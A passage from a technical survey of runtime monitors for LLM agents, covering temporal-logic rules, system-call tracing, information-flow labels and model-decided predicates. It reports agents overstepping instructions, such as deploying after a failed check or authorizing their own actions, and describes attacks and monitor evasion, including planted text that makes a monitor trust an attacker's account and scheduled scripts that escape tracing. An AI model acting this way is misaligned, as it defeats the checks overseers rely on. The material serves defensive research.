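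In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call, but every argument was a legitimate value. A second rent payment to the user's real landlord would be such a call. The record contains the call, but the predicates return the same results as for an honest payment, so the two runs form an indistinguishable pair. Value matching also tracks only copied text, so it misses information that the model has rewritten in its own words.

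### A vocabulary read off the run

Some rules don't name any particular tool. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces the written instructions that come with agent "skills", packages of instructions, scripts and tools. One instruction requires the agent to validate certain intermediate results before a later step uses them. In one run the result is an estimate of how a camera moved, and in another it might be a spreadsheet, so an engineer who fixes the predicates in advance can't list them all.

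VIGIL first converts every call to a record in the same format, containing an action, a set of named arguments, a status (success or error) and a shortened copy of the output. Reading a file gives the same action whether the agent used a shell command or a dedicated tool. The system then collects all the actions, argument names and values that occur in the run as the vocabulary for the rules. A language model translates the written instructions into formal rules using this vocabulary, and ordinary code rejects any rule that contains other words. A logic solver checks the remaining rules against the recorded events.

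The main example is a run that processes dashcam video. The agent estimates the camera's motion, uses the estimate M to align the frames, produces a mask of the moving objects and validates the mask. Every call looks normal, but the agent never validated M. VIGIL uses a shared variable x to express the rule that an alignment step whose `transform` is x requires an earlier validation whose `target` is x. No earlier validation has M as its `target`, so the solver reports the alignment step as the violation.

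VIGIL treats the record as a closed world, meaning that it assumes any event missing from the record did not happen. This assumption lets the monitor reach firm verdicts, but gaps in the record can make those verdicts wrong. The monitor misses a violation if the collector loses a forbidden network call, and it raises a false alarm if the collector loses a validation that the agent did carry out. Li and colleagues assume that the collector loses nothing.

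In real skills, a missing event can be a violation. Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 runs of published skill packages, with external commands replaced by harmless stand-ins, and confirmed 34 violations among 44 alerts. In one, instructions from the software company Databricks told the agent to stop if its command-line tool was missing or out of date. The version check didn't return a suitable version, but the agent issued the deployment commands anyway. Each command was ordinary on its own, and issuing them was a violation only because no successful check came first.

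For the main test, they labeled 152 recorded runs by hand, 72 with a violation and 80 without. They compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, Progent (which turns a policy into a list of permitted calls), and a language model that judged the whole trace.

| System | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Benign runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
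| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL caught 95.8% of violating runs (its recall). Its advantage nearly disappeared on AgentDojo and SafeAgentBench, where a single call usually reveals the violation. There it beat the best competitor by 0.1 and 0.3 points on F1, a score that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The comparison on the 152 runs also somewhat favors VIGIL, because Li and colleagues gave AgentSpec and Progent the closest rules that fit a single-call check and added no memory.

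Li and colleagues kept a run as a violation only if they could identify both the broken rule and the responsible events from the trace, and they discarded runs without enough evidence to judge. The 95.8% is therefore recall on violations identifiable from the trace, and the test doesn't measure how many other violations occurred.

They then removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. Without the step that extracts argument values, the monitor still received every tool call, but recall fell by 31.9 points to 63.9%. It caught 46 violating runs instead of 69, and false alarms rose from 8 to 13. The lost cases mostly depended on details such as paths, modes and target objects. Removing the structured form that guides the translation of the rules lowered recall by only 5.5 points. Ferrando's eight hand-built requests had shown that dropping incident numbers can cause a wrong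 verdict, and this test gives an idea of how often such details matter in recorded runs.

Deriving the vocabulary from the run adds time and can introduce errors. VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run on average, 4.05 of them for the language model's translation, while ContrAgent's check on SOPBench typically took about a tenth of a millisecond per call. In one case, an instruction restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the model dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that moved a single meeting. ContrAgent also uses a language model, but only to draft contracts before the run, and people review the drafts.

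Translation also raises a security concern, because the translating model receives samples of text from the run, and in VIGIL's threat model an attacker can plant text in documents that the agent reads. The checking code confirms that the draft's words occur in the run, but not that the rule still means what the instruction meant. Li and colleagues suggest storing translated rules for reuse. This would save time and keep the run's text away from the translator, but a stored rule contains no words for a tool that hasn't appeared before.

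### What happens inside a script

One of VIGIL's three misses involved a script called `secure_archive.py`. The instructions required the agent to check an archive's integrity before deleting the original file. The script created a ZIP file, failed to encrypt it because the password command had no effect, and immediately deleted the original. The trace contained only one event, the agent running the script. The writing and deleting happened inside the script, so neither became an event and the rule had nothing to apply to.

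A programmer who read this script before running it could spot the deletion at a glance, but reading can't work for all scripts. In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

The reason is easiest to follow with a deletion. Take any program P that only computes, and any input i. Now write a script with two lines:

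1. Run P on i.
2. Delete the ledger.

The script reaches its second line, which deletes the ledger, if and only if P eventually stops. A checker that could tell whether any given script ever deletes the ledger could therefore tell whether a given program stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program and input, so the checker can't exist. The same argument applies if the second line sends an email, opens a connection or has any other effect.

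The theorem still allows useful checks. A checker can easily tell whether a script's text contains the word `unlink`, although a script can delete files without it. A checker may also return "unknown", or accept only scripts in a restricted language. But no checker can accept every script, always return a yes or no, and always be right about whether the script deletes files.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes an analysis that computes an over-approximation, a set that includes every effect a script could have and possibly some it couldn't. If a script builds and executes new code, the analysis assumes that any effect is possible. In Metere's example, a skill declares that it uses the network and reads files, and the analysis finds that its script also writes to a cache. The set is guaranteed to include every possible effect only if the analyzer accounts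 for every construct. The released software searches for text patterns by default, so it could miss a construct that no pattern matches.

Even a perfect set of effects would not show whether a script follows the archive rule. It would list "writes a file" and "deletes a file", but not their order or whether a check came between them. A cautious shield could treat the whole script as a deletion without a check and block it. That would stop `secure_archive.py`, along with every script that checks its archive before deleting anything.

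### Text, tool calls, system calls and final effects

Rice's theorem restricts predictions about a program, but a monitor can still register a deletion when it happens. To do that it has to observe the run at another level. Programs delete files, start other programs and open connections by making requests to the operating system, known as system calls, and a monitor can record these instead of tool calls. It could also read the agent's text or inspect the files and databases afterwards. For the archive script, the four levels compare like this:

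| Level | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The agent's stated plan and its reply to the user | Whether the agent did what it wrote |
| Tool calls | The agent ran `secure_archive.py` with certain arguments | Everything the script did |
| System calls | The script wrote one file and then deleted another | What the user asked for, and whether reading a file counts as checking it |
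| Final effects | An unencrypted archive exists and the original is gone | The order of the steps, and any step that left no lasting change |

Only the text level covers the AgentDojo attacks carried out entirely in the agent's reply. But text is weak evidence about actions, because an agent may misdescribe a command or not mention it.

System calls have the opposite weakness. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that an agent writing a data-analysis script and a hijacked agent writing a malicious one can look the same at this level. Their tool therefore records both system calls and the agent's exchanges with the language model on the same machine, capturing outgoing messages before encryption and incoming ones after decryption. It links the two records by checking which program started which, whether an action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response,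 and whether a file name or command from the response reappears in the system call.

In one test, a web page with hidden instructions made a coding agent read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, from which a second language model identified the attack. This merging is also event typing, but it handles lower-level events and many more of them. Recording slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

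The links break when the effect is delayed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the agent writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler starts the script, which connects to the attacker's computer. A monitor of tool calls records the scheduling but not the connection. A monitor of system calls can record the connection and trace the script back to the agent's process, but not to the request behind it. AgentSight can't make that link either, because the scheduler isn't one of the agent's processes and an hour is far outside the time window it uses.

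AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the language model and attaches the label to the files that the agent writes. Any other program that opens a labeled file inherits the label. In the scheduling attack, this linked the outside connection to the original request. The recording slowed three programming tasks by at most 8%. The evidence for accuracy is weaker. It consists of two case studies, and Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. Both tools record events but don't block them, so a shield would need another component to hold back a system call.

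System calls also cover only what happens on the local machine. If the agent issues a refund through a payment company, that company's computers process it, and the local system calls show only that some program sent data over a connection. The tool call includes the refund amount and order number, so it is much more informative.

A monitor can settle some questions only by checking final effects. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies valid calls that the user approved but that break company policy because of a fact the agent never received. For example, an agent might share a document with a contractor whose access ended yesterday. The paper's system, Sentinel, keeps a graph of the organization's people, documents and relationships. It applies each proposed action to a copy of the graph, checks the result against the policy, and then allows the action,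 blocks it or asks for clarification. This lets a shield check final effects before the action runs, as long as the graph is up to date and the simulated action matches the real one.

An agent can reach the correct final state while breaking the rules along the way. The benchmark τ²-bench scores customer-service agents by the state of the database at the end of the conversation. Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 of its recorded runs against 37 rules from the written policies. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 reached the right final state on all four attempts for 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the area. When they also required that it break no rule, the figure was zero in every area.

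Most of that drop came from one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures for the three areas were 59%, 26% and 19%. Other violations were more serious. In the telecom tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of the runs where it reached the right final state. The final database is the same whether or not the agent looked first. The 37 rules also miss some violations, because Xiao and colleagues could include only rules that can be checked from tool names, arguments and call order. They had to leave out every rule that depends on facts in the database.

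## How much history and data flow the monitor must keep

To check whether a supervisor approved a refund, how long ago the approval came, or where the agent got the account number, a monitor has to store information about earlier events, and how much it stores depends on the rule. The refund call alone doesn't show these things, even if it has the right type and a permitted amount.

### Four kinds of rule

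Kekatos and colleagues write their rules in metric first-order temporal logic. It extends linear temporal logic with time limits and with variables that stand for values such as account numbers. Here is one rule of each kind, with what a monitor has to store to check it:

| What the rule needs | Formula | What the monitor stores |
|---|---|---|
| The current call | □ ∀x (refund(x) → x ≤ 42) | Nothing |
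| Earlier events about the same object | □ ∀o (delete(o) → ◆ approved(o)) | Every approved object |
| Elapsed time | □ ∀o (export(o) → ◆[0,24] consent(o)) | The time of the latest consent for each object |
| The origin of a value | □ ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p)) | Every account number that a lookup returned |

The symbol □ means "at every point in the run", ∀ means "for every", and → means "implies". ◆ means "now or at some earlier point", and ◆[0,24] restricts this to the last 24 hours. So the second formula means that whenever the agent deletes an object o, somebody has already approved its deletion. In the first formula, x is an amount in dollars. In the last formula, p is an account number, and known_payee(p) is true when a lookup returns p.

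Like the payee rule's set of account numbers, the set of approved objects can grow without limit. A time limit lets the monitor delete old consents. It needs to keep only the latest consent for each object, because if that one is too old, all the earlier ones are too. It can delete even the latest one after 24 hours. Similarly, to enforce "no more than two adjustments of a device within six hours", the monitor needs only the times of the last two adjustments of each device.

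The payee rule has the same logical form as the deletion rule, but the deletion rule relies on an approval from someone with the authority to give it, while the payee rule relies on software to infer from text in the trace that a payee is known. The monitor therefore also depends on where that text came from.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested such rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, without running an agent. Their software assigned a type to each recorded call and logged the typed events, and an existing monitor, MonPoly, checked the STAC log against the rules. Anyone can repeat a test like this exactly, but it can't show what an agent would do after a shield blocked one of its calls.

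They started with five generic rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one class of action:

- destroying something, such as deleting a file or canceling a booking
- removing a protection, such as disabling a safeguard
- committing money
- sending or sharing data
- changing a setting or operating a device

The rules flag a run if any of the five fires.

| Recorded runs | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
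|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | No benign runs in the collection |

For STAC, the figure counts only alarms on the final, harmful step. In these tests, any alarm on a run without an attack counts as false, even if the run breaks the literal rule by acting without an approval.

The main AgentDojo runs come from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, now an old model. Across recordings from 22 models without added defenses, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and false alarms from 16.7% to 34.8%. These rates will differ for an agent that attackers hijack in a different way or that uses different tools for its ordinary work.

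The temporal logic itself worked as intended. Three monitors flagged the same 347 STAC chains: MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked correctness proof, and the independently developed DejaVu. All three used the same typed log, so their agreement doesn't show whether the types were right.

The larger problem is that the rules require approvals, and AgentDojo contains none. Each run has a single user message, which states the task, and none of the benchmark's 68 tools grants an approval. Every risky action therefore breaks a rule, so the verdict depends only on the type of action, and a list of suspicious tool names would have given the same results. This is why the five rules flagged most of the legitimate banking runs. On travel tasks, which involve few payments or messages, they caught only 16.5% of the attacks and flagged 11.1% of the benign runs.

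STAC has more conversation, averaging 2.61 user messages per run, but the user gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of its 483 chains. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose rules require the agent to ask before it changes anything. The user gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of those runs, so approvals appear in recordings when the user has a chance to give them. However, τ-bench contains no labeled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how well an approval rule would catch one.

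On AgentDojo, an alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, typically one call earlier. These early alarms are not necessarily useful for prevention, because ordinary actions also trigger the generic rules. An early alarm may have come from a payment the user asked for, in a run where the attack succeeded later.

### Adding one field at a time

To find out what each piece of information contributes, Kekatos and colleagues hid most fields in the banking runs from the monitor, then restored them step by step. They used only the financial rule, so the starting figures are lower than those for all five rules together.

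| Information available | Attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Plus the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Plus a trustworthy source for known payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Plus an approval identifier | could not test | could not test |
| Plus time and system state | could not test | could not test |

A monitor that receives only the type of action flags every transfer. If it also receives the recipient, it can apply the payee rule and flag only transfers to accounts that aren't on record. This change nearly halved the false alarms, but the monitor detected 53 fewer of the 576 attacks. By design, the rule allows any transfer to a recorded payee, including one that an attacker requested.

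The benign sample has only 25 runs, so the drop from 44.0% to 24.0% is a change from 11 runs to 6. Pooling the recordings from all the models gives firmer evidence, with 75 fewer false alarms in 700 benign banking runs. A similar rule for office tasks, which fires only on emails to people outside the user's directory, lowered false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% but also lowered detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

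If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, even the better banking rule would raise mostly false alarms. Out of 10,000 runs, it would flag 70 of the 100 attacked runs and 2,376 of the 9,900 benign ones, so about 3% of its alarms would be real. A bank could perhaps use it to choose runs for closer review, but not to block payments automatically.

The last two rows are empty because the 1,545 banking runs contain no approval events and record the order of calls but not their times. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source, an approval identifier, a session identifier, the state before and after, and the trust domain. All of this is available when the agent makes the call, so recording it should add little overhead.

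### Rules about elapsed time

The benchmarks have no timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test the timed rules. In the log for the consent rule, a user consents at hour 0. An export at hour 12 passes, and the same export at hour 48 is a violation. The user consents again at hour 50, and an export at hour 60 passes. MonPoly gave the right verdict each time. This confirms that the logic can express such rules and that the monitor evaluates them correctly, but it doesn't measure how often agents break them.

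A monitor that checks the order of events but not the time between them can miss an action that comes too late. A companion study, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026), simulated an agent that plans medical evacuations. The test runs contained six violations of the rules about history. A version of DejaVu without time windows found five. It missed the sixth, in which every clearance was in place and in the right order, but the aircraft launched more than an hour after the report of an urgent casualty.

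They also point out an easy mistake in writing the log. One tool call can make several facts true at once, for instance that a record has a new location and that a channel is open. If the software logs these as successive steps, a monitor that counts steps will overestimate how much time has passed, and an approval can expire too early. This is the reverse of the filtering problem described earlier, in which dropped events made a stale approval look fresh. Their software gives all the facts from one call the same timestamp.

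The same study compared its monitors with a guardrail that judged each call without any history. The guardrail missed 67% of the attacks and refused 33% of the benign runs. These percentages mean little by themselves, because there were only nine attacks and nine benign runs, and Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues had designed them around their own rules. But the cause of both kinds of error also applies to other agents. Without history, the guardrail couldn't check whether someone had authorized the release of a record, so it had to treat authorized and unauthorized releases alike.

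### How accurate the typing was

All of these rules depend on the step that assigns types to calls. Kekatos and colleagues tested their keyword search on 54 tool names they had labeled by hand. The search gave the right main type for 47 (87.0%). Of its assignments to risky classes, 90% were correct (precision), and it found 84% of the risky-class assignments it should have made (recall). It was weakest on tools that send data out, where it found four of six.

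The list of words for approvals included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack". The software therefore counted every call to a tool with "slack" in its name, such as `invite_user_to_slack`, as an approval. There were 595 such calls, and each one suppressed all the later rules in its run. Correcting this raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. Another search word, "transaction", had made the software count harmless lookups of past transactions as financial actions. Together, the two corrections raised overall detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%.

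Kekatos and colleagues then reran the test with other ways of assigning types:

| Typing | AgentDojo attacks flagged | AgentDojo benign runs flagged | STAC attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, as in the main results | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Hand-made labels where available | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Keyword search, ignoring ambiguous tools | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

Surprisingly, the more accurate, hand-made type labels raised detection by about ten points but false alarms by nearly fifteen. They brought more calls under the five rules, and since these recordings contain no approvals, ordinary work breaks the rules as readily as an attack does, a problem that better typing can't fix.

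### When an attacker can write the history

The payee rule is more precise than a rule about types because it uses the history of the run. But some of that history is text from outside, which an attacker may be able to influence. Kekatos and colleagues found that planted text could make their monitor treat an attacker's account as a known payee. The monitor then passed 94.0% of the 403 attacked banking runs it had previously flagged and 99.0% of the 203 flagged office runs, although the agent's actions were the same as before.

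The defense is to trust a value only if it came back in answer to a lookup the agent issued. The monitor records each lookup when the agent makes it, matches the answer to that request, and adds only the account numbers in that answer to the list of known payees. Text that doesn't answer a request adds nothing to the list, even if it looks like a tool result. With this change, none of the planted text in the test worked, and the monitor flagged the same number of attacks and benign runs as before.

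The second and third rows of the banking table are identical because the weak and strong versions of the rule give the same results when nobody tries to deceive the monitor. An ordinary benchmark therefore can't distinguish them. The defense assumes that the lookup tool is trustworthy, and it does not help if an attacker can get a false entry into the bank's records or produce a lookup that matches the planted value.

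Approvals can be false as well. In the evacuation study, the agent could use the tools that grant authority, so it could authorize its own actions. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues fixed this by recording who issued each approval and rejecting any that came from the agent. The same check would have caught the deletion in the STAC example, where the agent called the confirmation tool itself.

### Labels as a compressed history

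A list of known payees lets a monitor answer one narrow question about where a value came from. Information-flow control is more general and stores less. It labels every piece of data and combines the labels whenever the agent combines the data.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents in a system called Fides. Each label has two parts. The integrity part is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality part lists the people who may read the data. If z is derived from x and y, its label is the join of theirs:

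label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The join ⊔ always takes the more restrictive option. If either source is untrusted, the result is untrusted. Only people who could read both sources may read the result, so the join of two reader lists is their intersection. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's inbox contains an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures and another email from Marco. A reply that draws on both has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own.

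Nobody knows which parts of the prompt a language model used for a particular output. Fides therefore joins the labels of everything in the prompt and applies the joined label to whatever the model produces, including its next tool call. Before that call runs, ordinary code checks the labels. A consequential call, such as a payment, must come from trusted data. A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is on the reader list. If the call runs, its result inherits the labels of the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool read.

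The label is a heavily compressed history. Reading the same email twice gives the same label as reading it once, and the order of reading makes no difference. With ten possible readers there are 2¹⁰ reader lists and two integrity levels, so a run of any length leaves the conversation in one of 2,048 states. A finite automaton can track these states, though it can't track the list of known payees.

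Labels don't stop every leak, because someone who can observe which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the secret data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secret data doesn't flow directly into public places. Noninterference, the hyperproperty described earlier, would also rule out leaks through the agent's decisions, but they consider it too restrictive. In practice, it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

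### Why labels block too much

In both of the earlier banking runs, the agent reads the inbox before it sends money. Anyone can send an email, so the inbox is untrusted, and once the agent reads it, the whole conversation is untrusted too. The label check therefore blocks both the transfer to the attacker and the payment to the supplier. The two runs are again an indistinguishable pair, this time because the label doesn't record whether the account number came from the email or from the bank.

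Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to an ordinary GPT-4o agent and ran it on AgentDojo without any attacks. Its completion rate fell sharply, from 98.8% to 37.5% on the banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on the Slack tasks.

Fides reduces this problem by keeping untrusted data out of the main model's prompt. When a tool returns an untrusted value, Fides stores it and shows the model only a name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. If the task requires reading them, a second, isolated language model with no access to tools does so, and Fides stores its answer under another name.

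Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. The steps are:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and Fides hides their text.
2. The isolated model answers one question about them, yes or no: is there a request for a meeting?
3. The main model reads that answer and decides whether to continue.
4. If so, the isolated model extracts the date and the participants into another hidden value.
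5. The main model passes that value to the calendar tool.

An attacker who wrote one of the emails can still influence a yes-or-no answer or supply a false date. But a single bit can't carry instructions, so the attacker can't use it to make the main model do something unrelated, such as forward the inbox. Costa and colleagues therefore include the answer's type in the label, which lets a policy accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted free text. Their experiments didn't use this feature because few AgentDojo tasks need it.

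A designer could treat the supplier's invoice in a similar way by letting the isolated model choose only from the payees in the account history. The email could then affect which known payee gets the money, but could not cause a payment to a new account. The amount would still come from the email, so it would need its own rule.

With the checks on, Fides completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks, well above the ordinary agent with labels. An unprotected agent let 152 attacks through, and none succeeded with the checks on, once Costa and colleagues had removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. However, they had marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A company has no such list of future attacks, and if it wrongly marks a source as trusted, attacks through that source can get past the checks.

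CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses a stricter form of the same division between two models. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan using only the user's request, and another processes untrusted data without access to tools. A special interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. CaMeL differs from Fides mainly when the agent needs to read something before deciding what to do. CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas a Fides agent can choose to read a hidden value, which makes its conversation untrusted.

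The policy checks matter as much as the separation. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without the checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one group succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

### How many tasks still get done

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 77%, but other reports are less favorable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL substantially reduced the number of tasks completed, though more capable models generally performed better under its restrictions. Completion rates depend on the model and on how strict the policies are, so the 77% isn't directly comparable with the figures for Fides below.

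The most recent figures for Fides come from Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to labels. Those studies measured what a labeled agent could do without any human help, then compared it with an unprotected agent that could do whatever it liked. In practice, many companies require a person to approve an unprotected agent's risky actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the approvals too. These are their results with GPT-5 on AgentDojo, without attacks:

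| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every risky call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia, the successor to Fides, applies the same checks but tells the model about the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them. It also lets the user vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten separate actions.

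This saves a lot of clicking, but it makes each decision matter more. A user who vouches for an email containing hidden instructions allows everything that follows. Kolluri and colleagues assume, but did not test, that people would recognize and stop an attack. Prudentia also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o, it completed only 42.5% of the tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for Fides.

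Microsoft added Fides to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), a single untrusted item still makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. The software also treats any tool without a label as trusted and public, so forgetting a label causes a miss rather than a false alarm.

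Even correct labels can't settle every case. Sometimes a user asks the agent to make whatever payment a document specifies. The document is untrusted, but the user wants the agent to follow it, and an honest bill has the same label as one that an attacker has altered. Telling them apart requires someone or something to judge what the document says. *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies such payments as one of the cases that several independently built systems leave unresolved, and describes them as a limit of information-flow defenses in general.

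## Features that depend on meaning

Suppose a pharmacy's agent answers customers through a tool called `send_reply`. One reply gives the correct dose of a painkiller, and another reads, "If it still hurts, just finish the strip." The second reply is dangerous only because of what its text means. Both calls have the same type, recipient and provenance, and neither run is missing an approval.

Kekatos and colleagues call rules that depend on a text's meaning "content-semantic" and say that structural monitoring can't check them. Examples include rules against harmful advice, misleading statements and disclosure in paraphrase. An agent that never looked for complaints misleads the user if it says "I found no complaints about this product", even though the statement is true. If an employee's medical file says "diabetes" and the agent tells a colleague that "she'll need breaks for her insulin",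 the message reveals the illness without using the word. About 29% of the STAC cases depend on meaning, and a structural monitor can flag those only if the agent delivers the text through a risky type of call.

### What happens to the guarantee

To enforce such a rule, a designer usually has to let a language model or another trained classifier decide the predicate. Take the rule that no message may reveal the medical file until the employee consents:

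¬reveals W consents

It has the same form as the refund rule, so the same three-state automaton can check it. The automaton still processes the model's answers exactly, but its verdict now depends on those answers, which may be wrong.

A wrong "yes" to *reveals* causes a false alarm, and a wrong "no" lets one leak through. A wrong "yes" to *consents* does more damage because it moves the automaton to *cleared*, and every later leak in that run then passes.

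A weaker guarantee still holds. If the model gives n answers in a run, and each is wrong with probability at most ε, then the verdict is wrong with probability at most nε, whether or not the mistakes are independent. With 100 answers and an error rate of 0.01%, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 1%. With an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The bound also applies only to text like that used to measure ε, and an attacker will look for wordings that the model gets wrong.

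Ferrando argues against accepting a language model's contributions to a monitor uncritically, and says the monitor should fall back on classical checking when they prove unreliable. He mainly discusses models that predict future events. A predicate like *reveals* has no exact version to fall back on, so the fallback has to be a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages after the agent reads the file.

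### Two results on the same 571 records

R-Judge contains 301 unsafe and 270 safe records of agent behavior, covering ten types of risk. Kekatos and colleagues replayed the records against their five generic rules, which require approvals for risky classes of action. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent, with contracts based on R-Judge's list of risks.

| | Five generic rules | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|
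| Unsafe records flagged (of 301) | 71 (23.6%) | about 262 (87.0%) |
| Safe records flagged (of 270) | 44 (16.3%) | about 8 (3%) |

The ContrAgent counts follow from its reported recall of 87.0% and precision of 97.0%.

The generic rules flagged unsafe records only about 1.5 times as often as safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a structural signature in the records, most of which involve privacy leaks, misinformation or unsafe advice. They expect other rule-based checkers of single calls to do no better. But ContrAgent did far better without a language model in the checking loop, so the lack of a structural signature can't be the whole explanation.

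Part of the difference comes from the rules' vocabulary. The generic rules check what type of action the agent took and whether an approval came first, but only two of the 571 records contain an explicit approval. ContrAgent can also search arguments, tool results, user messages and the agent's replies for text patterns. Xiao and colleagues class these searches as structural because they are deterministic. A fixed pattern can therefore catch a phrase in a record even when the record is about harmful content.

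Xiao and colleagues also say that their results on both R-Judge and AgentDojo come mainly from one contract, which requires a new confirmation before the agent sends anything after reading untrusted content. Kekatos and colleagues found no user confirmations in the R-Judge records, so the contract would seem to flag every such send there. That works if the safe records rarely contain such sends, but an office agent that reads and answers email would trigger the contract all day.

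The other part is probably fitting to the benchmark. A language model drafted the contracts from R-Judge's risk taxonomy and people reviewed them, so both had information about which kinds of harm the test contains. ContrAgent applies seven contracts to each record, and Xiao and colleagues don't report setting any records aside for a final test. Its F1 score of 91.8% is above the human baseline of about 89% and well above the 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge. Fixed patterns that beat people at judging safety probably reflect some regularities of the benchmark.

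The two results don't show how much of the gap comes from each cause. Rewording the unsafe records while keeping the harm would be one way to find out. Contracts about the order of actions would still catch the reworded records, but contracts that depend on particular phrases would not.

### How small errors add up

A model-decided predicate can look accurate on single events and still be unusable over a long run. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in 100 events is

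1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep that chance at 5%, the rate per event would have to be about 0.05%, roughly twenty times lower.

The same arithmetic applies to misses when the rule depends on history. If the employee never consents but the model wrongly detects consent in 1% of messages, there is a 63% chance that the monitor will have allowed the agent to reveal the file after 100 messages, and that chance grows as the conversation gets longer.

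Real mistakes are rarely independent, because similar events tend to get similar answers. Here are three cases with the same 1% rate per event:

| How the mistakes are related | Runs with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| All 100 events independent | 63% |
| Ten groups of ten similar events, with one shared answer per group | 9.6% |
| One shared answer for the whole run | 1% |

All three cases average one false alarm per run. In the last one, 99 runs out of 100 have no false alarms and the other has 100. Someone who knows only the rate per event can't tell which case applies, so the chance of a false alarm in a given run could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

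Correlated mistakes make interruptions rarer, but they also remove the benefit of having a second chance to catch a leak. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of leaks and the agent leaks the same fact in five messages. If the mistakes are independent, all five get through only 0.03% of the time. If the classifier fails because it doesn't recognize a certain wording, all five may get through 20% of the time. Adding a second model as a judge has the same weakness if both models misread the same sentences. Assigning types to tools by keyword is much simpler, but it also produces correlated mistakes, which Kekatos and colleagues describe as systematic, not random.

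### Combining exact and model-decided predicates

A designer can limit the damage by using models only for the predicates that need them, but then has to decide what the monitor does when a model is unsure. The simplest choice is to resolve that uncertainty before applying the logic. TemporalGuard, a system by Cohen and colleagues, takes broadly this approach to checking conversations. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reports that TemporalGuard turns messages into propositions and checks them with past-time linear temporal logic. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) states that TemporalGuard's rules cover the conversation up to the moment of enforcement.

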